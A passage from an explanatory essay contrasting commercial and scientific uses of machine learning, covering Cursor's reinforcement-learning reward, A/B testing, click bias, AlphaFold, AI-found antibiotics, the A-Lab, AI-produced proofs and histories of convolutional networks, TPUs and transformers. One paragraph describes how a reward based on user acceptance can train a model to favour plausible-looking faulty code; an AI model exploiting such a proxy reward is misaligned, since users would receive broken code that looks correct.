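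Cursor instead trained the main model to hold back. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Jackson and colleagues give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

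0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25 percent. At a 40 percent chance of acceptance, the expected reward is 0.15 and the model should make the suggestion. At 10 percent it is −0.15, and the model should stay silent. Somebody at Cursor chose the 25 percent, and could have made the assistant more talkative by choosing 10. The threshold comes from a judgement about how much interruption programmers will put up with. (The real reward also takes account of the size of a suggestion and of jumps to other parts of the code.)

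The need to retrain quickly comes from the mathematics of the method. For each suggestion, the algorithm works out which small changes to the model's parameters would have made that suggestion more likely. It multiplies these changes by the reward and averages over many suggestions:

direction of update = average of [reward × gradient of log(probability of the suggestion)]

Each update makes the model more likely to repeat accepted suggestions and less likely to repeat rejected ones. But the average is correct only if the suggestions came from the model that is being updated, and after one update, the old records come from the previous version. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects their reactions before updating it again, in a cycle that takes one and a half to two hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, most other providers of language models release a new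 one every few months.

If requests arrived evenly through the day and all went to the newest version, each cycle would cover 25 to 33 million requests. The flaviolin laboratory could test at most fifteen recipes in three days, so a method that needs millions of new results for each small step would be useless there. This contrast is the clearest support so far for the claim that feedback loops shape the methods, although Cursor adapted a general technique by fitting the reward and release schedule to its product.

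The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted the ones it made at a rate 28 percent higher. Multiplying the two gives

0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

So the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Cursor doesn't publish the acceptance rate, but suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. In the same period, the new model would make 79, and users would still accept about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. On these figures, the new model offered about as much help with about 30% fewer unwanted suggestions. That makes it easier for users to concentrate, but it doesn't mean the model writes better code.

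### Choosing a winner without an explanation

Before replacing a model, a company can compare it with the new one in an A/B test. Suppose a company shows its present model to a million randomly chosen users and a new model to another million. In the first group 2.0 percent of users click on something the model recommends, and in the second 2.1 percent do. The standard error, which indicates how much the difference would vary by chance, is

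√(0.020 × 0.980 / 1,000,000 + 0.021 × 0.979 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0002

or 0.02 percentage points. The observed difference of 0.1 points is five times as large, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. The true difference probably lies between 0.06 and 0.14 points.

Because the company assigned users to models at random, it can conclude that the new model caused the extra clicks, which a held-out test could not show. The sample is also larger than many scientists can obtain. But like Google's keyboard test, the experiment measures how users respond to a product. The new model may have found more relevant items, responded a little faster, or favoured more sensational headlines, and any of these could produce the same 0.1-point increase. The company sometimes runs further tests to separate these explanations, if the answer would help it design the next version. It can also release the new model and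 start work on another without knowing which explanation is right.

A test of this kind needs many users. With 10,000 people in each group, the standard error would be 0.2 points, twice the size of the difference, so the test could not reliably detect it. Halving the standard error requires four times as many users. Large companies can therefore find and keep small improvements that a start-up could not detect, an advantage of scale separate from having more training data. Small improvements matter because they compound, so that fifteen successive gains of 5 percent would double the click rate.

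Running many tests produces false positives. If a company tries 100 changes that make no difference, and keeps any that appear better by at least two standard errors, it will keep two or three by chance on average. This does the company little harm, because the new model is just as good as the one it replaced. But a scientist who published them as discoveries would be reporting effects that don't exist.

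### When a model makes its own evidence

Users can click only on what a model has shown them, and many choose whatever is at the top, so their clicks depend partly on what the model displayed and where. Training the product's model on those clicks can therefore cause serious errors.

Take another invented search with two good pages. If users looked carefully at both, 60 percent would prefer page B. But 70 percent click the top result without looking further, and the search engine happens to put page A there. Page A then gets all of those careless clicks and 40 percent of the careful ones:

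page A's share = 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.82

In the log, 82 percent of users chose A and 18 percent chose B. A new model trained on the log will keep A at the top, and next month's log will look the same. The model will accurately predict that 82 percent of users click on A, so more data of the same sort will make the company more certain of the wrong answer.

The company can fix this by showing the pages in random order to some users. Half of those users see B on top, where it gets 88 percent of the clicks, and half see it below, where it gets 18 percent. B averages 53 percent, so the company learns that it is the better page. The drawback is that some users get a worse ranking during the test. Cursor's training depends on random variation for a similar reason, since the model can't learn that a different suggestion would have worked better unless it sometimes makes one.

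De Unánue and Sobrino describe the same difficulty in public services. One of their examples is a system that predicts which patients with HIV are likely to stop attending their clinic, so that staff can call them. If the calls work, the patients at greatest risk will keep coming. Their records will then look like those of patients who were never at risk, and a new model trained on these records without information about the calls could learn not to flag such patients. They also cite Perdomo and colleagues (2020), who mathematically defined the point at which a model's predictions match the results of acting on them. A model can reach this point and still make poor decisions, as page A shows.

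Training can fail in a different way when the reward measures the wrong thing. In Cursor's simplified scheme, a faulty line that a programmer accepts in a hurry gives the model the same 0.75 reward as a correct one. If programmers accept plausible-looking errors more often than correct code that looks odd, training will favour the errors. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, a report on a newer model for Copilot, uses a measure that partly addresses this. Along with a 12 percent higher acceptance rate, it gives a 20 percent increase in characters that users both accepted and kept. This second measure excludes faulty lines that programmers notice and delete, but it still counts the ones they miss.

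### Speed, cost and silence about failures

These products favour models that are fast and cheap to run. If each of Cursor's 400 million daily requests cost a hundredth of a cent, the bill would be $40,000 a day, and a model ten times as expensive would raise it to $400,000. Speed matters because even a good suggestion is useless if it arrives after the programmer has typed the next character. GitHub lists a threefold increase in its new model's text generation speed alongside the gains in acceptance. A scientist who runs a model once to choose next month's experiment can usually wait an hour for a better answer.

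The products also mainly record what users reveal quickly. A company receives a click or a press of the Tab key within seconds, but it may never learn whether a search left somebody with a false belief or whether a piece of code failed two years later. It can try to correct for this, as Google does by paying people to rate search results, but unlike clicks, those ratings cost money. This reliance on quick signals probably comes more from the kind of product that internet companies sell than from the wish to make a profit, since drug companies and aircraft makers also sell products but have to wait years to learn how well some of them work.

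The court record and the companies' own reports have different weaknesses as evidence. Google did not choose what to disclose in court, and each side had lawyers looking for errors in the other's account. But the public version of the ruling omits some figures that Google considers sensitive, including the exact share of its search logs that it used to train RankEmbed. Cursor and GitHub wrote their reports voluntarily, for an audience that includes possible customers. Cursor gives percentage changes without the starting rates or a margin of error, and it doesn't say whether the comparison was a randomized test. It reports one successful model, but not how many versions it abandoned or whether the code that programmers accepted was good.

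## Case reports from the sciences

In a laboratory that uses a model, someone has to choose, pay for and interpret each test, without the stream of free data that user clicks provide. One cycle of hypothesis and experiment can take weeks or years. Well-documented cases show what a model contributed, what people understood afterwards, and who funded the work.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

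DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a free archive where biologists have deposited protein structures from their experiments since 1971. Governments and charities paid for most of those experiments. AlphaFold also compares a protein with related proteins in other species. If a change at one position in the chain usually comes with a change at another, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because changing only one would spoil the fit between them.

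CASP, a contest held every two years, is an unusually strict test of protein structure prediction. The organizers collect structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, competitors predict them, and independent assessors score the predictions. Competitors can't train on unpublished structures, which rules out much of the leakage that auditors found in other fields. In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold beat every other entrant by a wide margin, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as experiments.

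How much the model contributed to this is debatable. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence in scientific discovery* points out that people chose how to represent the problem and the main processing steps, drawing on what they knew about protein structure. DeepMind's biologists and engineers had built a good deal of existing science into the design before training began.

Biologists can use a predicted structure as a hypothesis. Andrea Pauli's lab in Vienna studied how sperm attach to eggs, using a version of AlphaFold that predicts how proteins fit together. It placed a little-studied protein, Tmem81, in a group with two sperm proteins already known to matter for fertilization. When the researchers tested this prediction, male zebrafish and mice without Tmem81 were infertile, and further experiments supported the predicted grouping. In 2024 they offered an account of fertilization that covers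 both fish and mammals. The main sponsor of Pauli's institute is the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, so even this academic research had some company funding.

AlphaFold reveals much less about how proteins fold. Even a short chain could take up an astronomical number of shapes, yet many proteins fold into the right one in under a second. Biologists would like to know which parts form first and why some chains misfold, as they do in several diseases. AlphaFold was trained to predict the finished shape, which doesn't require modeling the steps that lead to it. It also usually gives one shape for a protein that switches between several. And if a mutation stops a protein from folding properly, AlphaFold may still predict almost the normal shape.

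Some of these gaps matter little to a biologist who needs a structure quickly. In their 2021 paper, Pion-Tonachini and colleagues counted the prediction of biological structures among AI's predictive successes in science, but used the word "understanding" to mean more than prediction. AlphaFold fits that description well, although a company built it and other people used it to gain understanding.

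DeepMind restricted access to its protein models more as they came closer to commercial use. It first worked with a European public laboratory to release free structure predictions for nearly every catalogued protein. AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to possible drugs, came out in 2024 as a website with daily limits and a ban on commercial use. Scientists complained that they could not check or extend the work, and some months later DeepMind gave academics the code.

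### Choosing the next experiment

AlphaFold's users choose their own experiments. In other projects, the model also recommends what to test, so its uncertainty matters as much as its predictions.

Suppose a model scores two candidate materials from 0 to 1. It predicts 0.80 ± 0.02 for candidate A and 0.60 ± 0.30 for candidate B. A company that had to put one of them into a product tomorrow would use A. A laboratory choosing its next test might instead use the rule

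score = prediction + k × uncertainty

where k is a number that somebody has to choose. With k = 1, the scores are

A: 0.80 + 0.02 = 0.82

B: 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90

and the laboratory tests B. This isn't recklessness. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the errors follow a bell curve, B has about a one-in-four chance of being better than A. After an accurate test, the laboratory can use B if it did well and go back to A if it did not. On average that gives a material worth about 0.85, compared with 0.80 for using A straight away and 0.60 for using B untested. The price is one experiment.

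With k = 0.5, A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.75, so the laboratory tests A, even though it already knows nearly everything about A. The rule switches to B when k passes about 0.71. A laboratory with money for a hundred tests can reasonably use a larger k than one with money for two.

The rule is meant to find a good material, and an engineer could use it without caring why the material is good. It can also serve scientific understanding, depending on where the uncertainty comes from. Researchers often estimate uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much they disagree. Suppose B's figure came from two models based on rival theories, one predicting 0.30 and the other 0.90. Their average is 0.60, and each prediction differs from it by 0.30. Testing B would then be a good way to find out which theory is wrong, and worth doing even if nobody wanted the material.

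Disagreement between models can also be a poor guide to where their predictions are wrong. In the rectangle example, each tree in a random forest gives the same output for a 20 by 20 rectangle as for a 10 by 10 one. The trees' outputs therefore vary no more for the large rectangle than for the small one, though every output for the large one is off by at least 300. A laboratory that relied on this variation to find unreliable predictions would see no reason to test large rectangles.

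### Antibiotics from halicin onwards

In 2020, Jonathan Stokes, Regina Barzilay, James Collins and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported one of the best-known discoveries made with a predictive model. They had tested which of more than two thousand compounds stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and trained a neural network to predict the result from a compound's atoms and bonds. They then used the network to rank several thousand other compounds, most of which researchers had already studied as drugs for other purposes, and tested those near the top.

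One compound, a failed diabetes treatment that researchers named halicin, killed many kinds of bacteria in the laboratory, including some that resist standard drugs. It also cleared infections in mice. Chemists might well have passed over it because its structure differs from that of most antibiotics.

The network predicted that halicin would stop bacteria from growing, but not how. Bacteria maintain a difference in electric charge and acidity across the cell membrane (in *E. coli*, the inner of two membranes) and use it as a source of energy. In lab experiments, the team recorded which genes the bacteria switched on, measured the membrane directly, and found that halicin disrupts this difference.

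In later projects, some of the explanation came from the models themselves. In 2023, Felix Wong, Collins and colleagues published a method that picks out the fragment of a molecule responsible for its high score. They used it to find a new group of compounds that kill MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium common in hospitals. This is what the 2021 paper calls explainability. A chemist can look for more molecules with the same fragment, but identifying the fragment doesn't show what it does inside a bacterium.

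In a case from 2025, researchers went further and used a model to propose how a drug works. Stokes, by then at McMaster University in Canada, and colleagues had found enterololin, a compound that attacks a few gut bacteria and spares most others. They used a second model to predict where on the bacterium's proteins the compound would attach, and it predicted a group of proteins that help build the outer membrane. The team then ran an experiment that could have refuted this prediction. They grew bacteria with the drug until some became resistant, and found the mutations in the genes for those same proteins.

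The same year, Collins's group used models to design new antibiotics, including one that kills the bacterium behind gonorrhoea and another that kills MRSA. Both worked in mice. Synthesis was a bottleneck, because a program can generate molecules that nobody knows how to make.

Governments and foundations provided much of the money for this research, partly because new antibiotics sell poorly. Doctors hold them in reserve to slow the spread of resistance, and patients who do get them take them for days rather than years. Many drug companies have left the field as a result. A model that finds good antibiotics is valuable to society but hard to turn into a profitable product, so one would expect scientific and industrial uses of the same method to differ here.

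### The A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2023. They began with compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable but that, as far as they knew, nobody had made. A model trained on published recipes proposed which powders to mix and how hot to bake them. Robots mixed and baked the powders, then took an X-ray pattern of the product. Another model compared the pattern with the one expected for the target. If the recipe had failed, an algorithm used the result to propose another. The team reported that the laboratory made most of its targets in about two and a half weeks.

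Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, Robert Palgrave of University College London and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that many of the automatic analyses were poor and that most of the reported successes shared the same error. In a hypothetical compound with equal amounts of two metals, for example, a computer calculation usually gives each metal its own fixed places in the crystal, because a regular pattern is easier to calculate. In a real furnace, the two metals may scatter over those places at random, and this random version can be a compound that chemists made decades ago. Its X-ray pattern is very similar to that of the regular version but lacks a few faint peaks, so an automatic analysis can easily miss the difference and report a known compound as new.

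Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better than the A-Lab had, but he defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defence of the robotics, though the discoveries remain in doubt.

The A-Lab's weakness was in how it interpreted its results. It was trained to recognize its targets from patterns calculated for the same idealized crystals assumed in the prediction, so a mistaken assumption in the hypothesis could carry over into the test without anybody noticing. The search engine that was trained on clicks on its own rankings had a similar problem. An experiment corrects a model only if the experimenters interpret the results independently of the model.

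Two years earlier, Pion-Tonachini and colleagues had written that the most important feature of self-driving laboratories was the translation of a model's findings into hypotheses that people could test and eventually understand, rather than the faster pace. By that measure, the A-Lab's most useful results may have been its failures. Ceder's team investigated why some targets would not form and found causes, such as slow reactions and evaporating ingredients, that chemists can take into account in other work.

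### Companies with their own laboratories

The A-Lab ran mainly on public money. Ekin Dogus Cubuk worked on it while at Google DeepMind. In 2025, he and Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, launched Periodic Labs, which plans to have AI systems propose materials and robots make them, then use the results to train the next version of the AI. Lila Sciences, founded by the American investment firm Flagship Pioneering, is building automated laboratories on a similar plan for biology, chemistry and materials. Isomorphic Labs, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, grew out of AlphaFold and designs drugs, partly under contracts with Eli Lilly and Novartis. By the end of 2025, each of the three companies had raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

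These companies combine the two loops shown separately in the 2021 paper. Periodic's loop includes a hypothesis and an experiment, but the data also improve a model that the company hopes to make money from. The commercial argument for owning a laboratory is that its data exist nowhere else. Language-model developers have already used much of the text on the internet, and published science is a biased sample of what happens in laboratories. If a chemist tries ten recipes and one works, the paper describes only that one. A company that runs the same ten recipes can train a model on all of them, and the model may learn more about where a reaction stops working from the nine failures than from another success.

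So a company could end up with a better record of failed experiments than the public has, and a good reason to keep it private. This seems to me a more important difference from university science than any difference in what the staff want to know.

The people at these companies may be as curious as their former colleagues, but outsiders will learn only what the companies decide to publish.

The US government is pursuing a similar plan through the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which aims to double scientific productivity within ten years by connecting AI agents, supercomputers and the national laboratories. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, identifies Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, a contributor to the 2021 paper, as one of the mission's main architects. Jeannot argues that national security and industrial competition, rather than the scientific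 community, set the mission's priorities. Public funding therefore doesn't guarantee that a project aims at understanding.

### Proofs that nobody has understood

Jeannot separates tools such as AlphaFold, where people define the problem and the training goal, from general-purpose models that look for their own way to solve an open problem. The computer scientist Donald Knuth gave an early example of the second kind in February 2026. He had worked on a combinatorics problem for several weeks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved it in a few hours and about thirty attempts.

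Much larger results followed. On September 8, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster comparing the moment to the chess computer Deep Blue's match with Garry Kasparov. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude.

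The Riemann hypothesis is about the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which mathematicians have a standard way of extending to values of s where the sum itself makes no sense. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers whose real part is exactly 1/2. If so, the prime numbers are spread out about as regularly as they could be.

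In mathematics, checking a proof takes the place of the experiment. Alpöge wrote the proof in about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, and that the code compiles and proves that exact statement. They also ran the proof through several independently written checkers, in case one of them had a bug. Two of the checkers come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

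So the result is correct, but hardly anybody can explain why it is true. Alpöge published no readable paper. The written version is about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, though Alpöge first joked that it was more than 250,000.

Mathematicians began explaining the proof at once. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one central inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of only 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Their edition for readers has 300,000 lines, so making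 a proof quick for a computer to check is evidently a different goal from making it possible for a person to follow.

Jeannot compares opaque theories to the moves of a chess engine, which players trust because the engine wins. A Lean proof gives better grounds for trust, because each step follows from earlier ones and readers can inspect it. But readers still lack the plan, the few ideas that make the rest seem natural. This difficulty differs from that of a neural network whose parameters nobody can interpret.

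A written explanation from an AI doesn't necessarily supply it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports an analysis by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen of the Navier–Stokes result, which came with a written proof and a Lean proof. The two did not correspond, so checking one did not show whether the other was correct. Torres also describes the opposite case, a 940-page proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI and that appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement. It was meant for human readers, and within hours some of them, using AI models, reported problems in it.

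Knowing that a statement is true is useful even without an explanation. Alpöge's proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis, and mathematicians had already proved many theorems that assumed this hypothesis. In 1976, for instance, Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, and his proof that it never fails assumed the broader version. Such theorems now hold unconditionally, and people can use them without knowing why the hypothesis is true, just as the Environmental Protection Agency could sort its compounds without a theory of how molecules break.

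Many mathematicians want human understanding as well as a correct proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but describes the road to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" as arduous. The institute, which offers $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis, says the principles behind its rules concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, argues that proofs were always a stand-in for the real goal, human understanding, and stop being a good one when a machine can produce them without that understanding. He proposes that universities give academic credit for compelling explanations much as they have for new proofs.

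Before the September announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) worried that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could do harm. He pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience what their fluid calculations can and cannot do, so the answer would not change their work much. The value lay in what mathematicians would learn while working on the problem, and a solution produced mainly by AI might spoil it as a source of further advances.

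Mathematicians can come to understand proofs produced with AI. By October, human experts had unpacked an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026). *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three results from November 20 by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a readable proof about fluids that three mathematicians had written with heavy AI assistance, but the same technology also produced the least digested result. How much understanding came with each proof depended a good deal on how people chose to use the model and what they wrote up.

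Anthropic and OpenAI paid for the models. Neither company needed the Riemann hypothesis for a product, but a famous proof is excellent publicity for a model that customers pay to use. The same piece of work can therefore serve both commercial and scientific goals, which complicates a simple contrast between them. The case fits the second claim of the 2021 paper better, because the companies produced answers and left most of the work of explaining them to mathematicians.

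### Authors on video

A research community's rules are better evidence of what it wants than the opinions of a few prominent members, because rules take up people's time. STOC, a leading annual conference on the theory of computing, adopted new rules for 2027 because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, authors can use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem, the area, or why anyone would study it. Uriel Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, had observed in August that work done almost entirely by AI was increasingly often as good as papers at the major conferences.

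Every submission therefore needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the result. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for the context, the main ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

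The last rule shows that the committee wants more than correct theorems, since a correct theorem can be turned down because of a bad talk. The committee allows both authors and reviewers to use AI if they disclose it, so it did not object to AI itself.

Besides wanting authors to understand their work, the committee feared receiving too many submissions, after about 800 at each of the two previous conferences. The compulsory video and a new limit of five submissions per author both discourage people from sending in papers by the dozen. STOC's public list nevertheless reached 1,665 papers. The committee also worried that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions, which would defeat the conference's purpose of letting researchers learn from one another. STOC's *Call for Papers* describes the rules as experiments and sets February 1, 2027 as the date for decisions, so it is too early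 to know whether the videos distinguish authors who understand their work from those who have only rehearsed.

### The missing failures

Collections of cases like these contain mostly successes. Halicin became famous, but a laboratory whose model ranked thousands of compounds and found nothing useful probably wrote no paper. A reader who sees five published successes therefore can't tell whether five laboratories tried the method or a hundred did.

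Some projects limit this problem by fixing their list of attempts in advance. CASP scores every entrant on the same proteins, including those the entrant predicts badly. The A-Lab team reported how many targets it had missed as well as how many it claimed to have made, which also let critics check its results. The mathematical results are harder to judge. In October OpenAI released 377 of them, most from a single prompt, according to Torres, but a success rate can't be calculated without the number of problems the model attempted.

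A single case also cannot show what would have happened without the model. Pauli's group might have found Tmem81 by another route a few years later, or never. Hill and Stein compared proteins that gained their first structure from AlphaFold with proteins that already had one. Their comparison is better suited to that question because it includes proteins about which nobody made a discovery.

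## Histories of particular methods

Pion-Tonachini and colleagues write that industry's goals drove much of the recent innovation in AI methods. They also date the first designs of today's data-driven AI technologies to the previous century. Both statements can be true if companies developed old ideas for new purposes. One way to check is to look at what problems a few of these methods were invented to solve, who developed and funded them, and what machines they ran on.

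### What each explanation predicts

If demand for products drove these methods, we would expect their inventors to have been working on product problems and their designs to reflect those problems. We would also expect methods that no company needed to have remained minor.

Companies might instead have mattered because they had the most compute and data. If so, a method could come from anywhere, and the most successful methods would be those that keep improving as models and datasets grow.

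Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, offered another explanation in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She says a "hardware lottery" occurs when an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals. On this account, a good idea may go unused for decades until the right chip exists.

The Stanford statistician David Donoho attributes most of the progress to sharing. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023), he argues that a field advances quickly once its researchers share data, share code that others can run immediately, and compete on common tasks with public scores. On this view, progress should be fast wherever all three are present, regardless of who funds the work or which method is popular.

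### Reading cheques at Bell Labs

Convolutional networks were the standard models for images in the 2010s. Their basic design came from research on vision. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for Japan's public broadcaster NHK, described a network modelled on the visual system of animals. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, trained a network of similar design to read handwritten postcodes. They used backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how each parameter affects a network's error.

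Such a network slides a small filter across the image and looks for the same pattern everywhere. On an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a filter of 5 by 5 pixels fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions. A network that learned separate weights for every position would need

576 × 25 = 14,400 weights

but a convolutional network uses the same 25 weights at all of them. It therefore needs fewer examples, and it can recognize a pen stroke wherever the writer put it.

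AT&T had a use for the network, and by the late 1990s a commercial system built on it was reading several million cheques a day. This supports the product explanation, since a company paid for the research and sold the result.

Bell Labs supported more than one kind of method. Vladimir Vapnik, who joined in 1990, developed a theory of learning that favoured simple models, as Koch and Peterson recount in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024). He saw it as addressing the problems of natural science and often compared it with Karl Popper's view that scientific theories must be refutable. Support vector machines, which came out of this work, became more popular than neural networks in the 1990s. Neural networks were slow and difficult to train, and they went out of fashion despite their use in a successful product.

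### ImageNet and AlexNet

Neural networks returned to favour through a university competition based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues at Princeton and Stanford built ImageNet to advance research on recognizing objects. The competition used about 1.3 million images. Labelling that many would normally have cost far too much for a university, so the researchers hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. According to Koch and Peterson, this let them pay less than the minimum wage.

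In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, AlexNet, in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. Its error rate was more than 10 percentage points lower than any other entry's. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats AlexNet's presentation that December as the start of the shift to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers.

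Koch and Peterson describe AlexNet as almost identical in design to LeCun's network of 1989. The main difference was size, as LeCun's network had about 10,000 parameters and AlexNet had 60 million. The Toronto researchers could train it because they used two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that manufacturers had developed for video games. GPUs do many simple calculations at once, which is what a neural network requires. Andrew Ng and students at Stanford had already shown that GPUs could greatly speed up training.

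A university team scaled up a company's method, using a university's data and chips that another industry had developed for gamers. The AI companies' goals don't explain this step. They invested after it, and Google and Facebook soon hired Hinton and LeCun.

There is some evidence that the use of ImageNet did not tie later methods to one narrow task, such as telling dog breeds apart. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers made as different from ImageNet as they could, except in size. When they retrained the main models of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. The competition evidently selected models that were useful beyond it, but they were still scored on prediction and not on what they revealed about vision.

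### A chip planned around voice search

Product demand is easiest to see in the history of Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip for running neural networks. Google had considered special chips since 2006 but decided that its data centres had enough spare capacity to do the work almost for free. That changed in 2013, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), when the company projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would have to double in size to run the neural networks that recognize speech.

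Google's engineers designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months. It did only inference, which means running a model that is already trained, and the company bought ordinary GPUs for training. The chip had 65,536 small multipliers that worked on 8-bit whole numbers. These are too coarse for most physical simulations but usually precise enough for a trained network's predictions, and multiplying them can take about a sixth of the energy of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. Because users were waiting for answers, the engineers aimed for reliably short response times and not just a high average speed. On Google's workload, the TPU was about 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPUs and general-purpose processors of the time.

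The work Google ran on its TPUs differed from what interested researchers. Most chip designers were trying to speed up convolutional networks, but in July 2016 these made up only 5 percent of that work, while simpler networks made up 61 percent.

The engineers also left out support for sparse networks, in which many of the weights are zero, because adding it would have delayed the chip. As a result of the company's deadline, the chip made dense networks more efficient to run but not sparse ones.

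### Why the transformer trains quickly

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google developed the transformer while working on translation, and introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They wanted a network that could make better use of parallel hardware than the recurrent networks then in use.

A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. It cannot process the fiftieth word until it has finished the forty-ninth, so most of a chip's multipliers may be idle. A transformer instead uses a calculation called attention, which passes information directly between every pair of words.

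Take the sentence "Anna dropped the vase and it broke". To work out what "it" refers to, the network gives each word three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The query represents what a word is looking for, the key what it has to offer, and the value the information it passes on. The network multiplies the query for "it" by each word's key to get a score. It turns the scores into weights with the formula

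weight on word j = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^(score) over all the words)

Suppose for simplicity that only three words count, and that the scores are 0 for "Anna", 2 for "vase" and 0 for "it". Then the weight on "vase" is

e² / (e⁰ + e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 9.39 ≈ 0.79

and the new representation of "it" is 79 percent the value of "vase". Nobody programs the scores. Training adjusts the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values until the translations improve.

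None of these calculations depends on the result for another word, so the chip can do them all at once. A 50-word sentence has 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, which can be processed in a single large matrix multiplication, the kind of operation GPUs do best. The correct translation is also known during training, so the network can be trained to predict all its words simultaneously, as long as the later words are hidden at each position. The finished model still has to translate a new sentence one word at a time.

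Attention has a cost, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. Vaswani and colleagues compare the amount of calculation in one layer, where n is the number of words and d is the length of the list that represents each word:

attention: n² × d

recurrent network: n × d²

With d = 512, attention needs about a tenth as much calculation as a recurrent layer for a 50-word sentence, but about ten times as much for a 5,000-word document. It was an excellent choice for translating sentences, which are rarely long enough for attention to need more calculation than a recurrent layer.

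The smaller of the two main transformers beat the best earlier system at translating English into German, using about a twenty-third of the compute. The larger one trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. Both were trained on public collections of translated sentences. A well-equipped university group could have afforded these final runs, although the Google team had also tried what its members call "countless model variants". In 2014, a group that included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal had introduced attention for translation as an addition to a recurrent network, and the Google team removed the recurrent part.

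Google's translation product played a role in the transformer's development, speed on GPUs guided its design, and public tests on shared data let everyone see that it worked. Companies' larger resources became decisive later. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used over four million times as much compute as the larger transformer of 2017.

### Preferences before chatbots

Learning from human preferences is now a standard way to make chatbots helpful, but it began as a way to train systems on tasks where people can recognize good behaviour without being able to define it in a formula. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Google's DeepMind used human judgements to train simulated robots and agents that played video games. They were partly concerned about safety, since a system that pursues a badly written goal may do something nobody wanted.

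A person watches two short clips and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score r so that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

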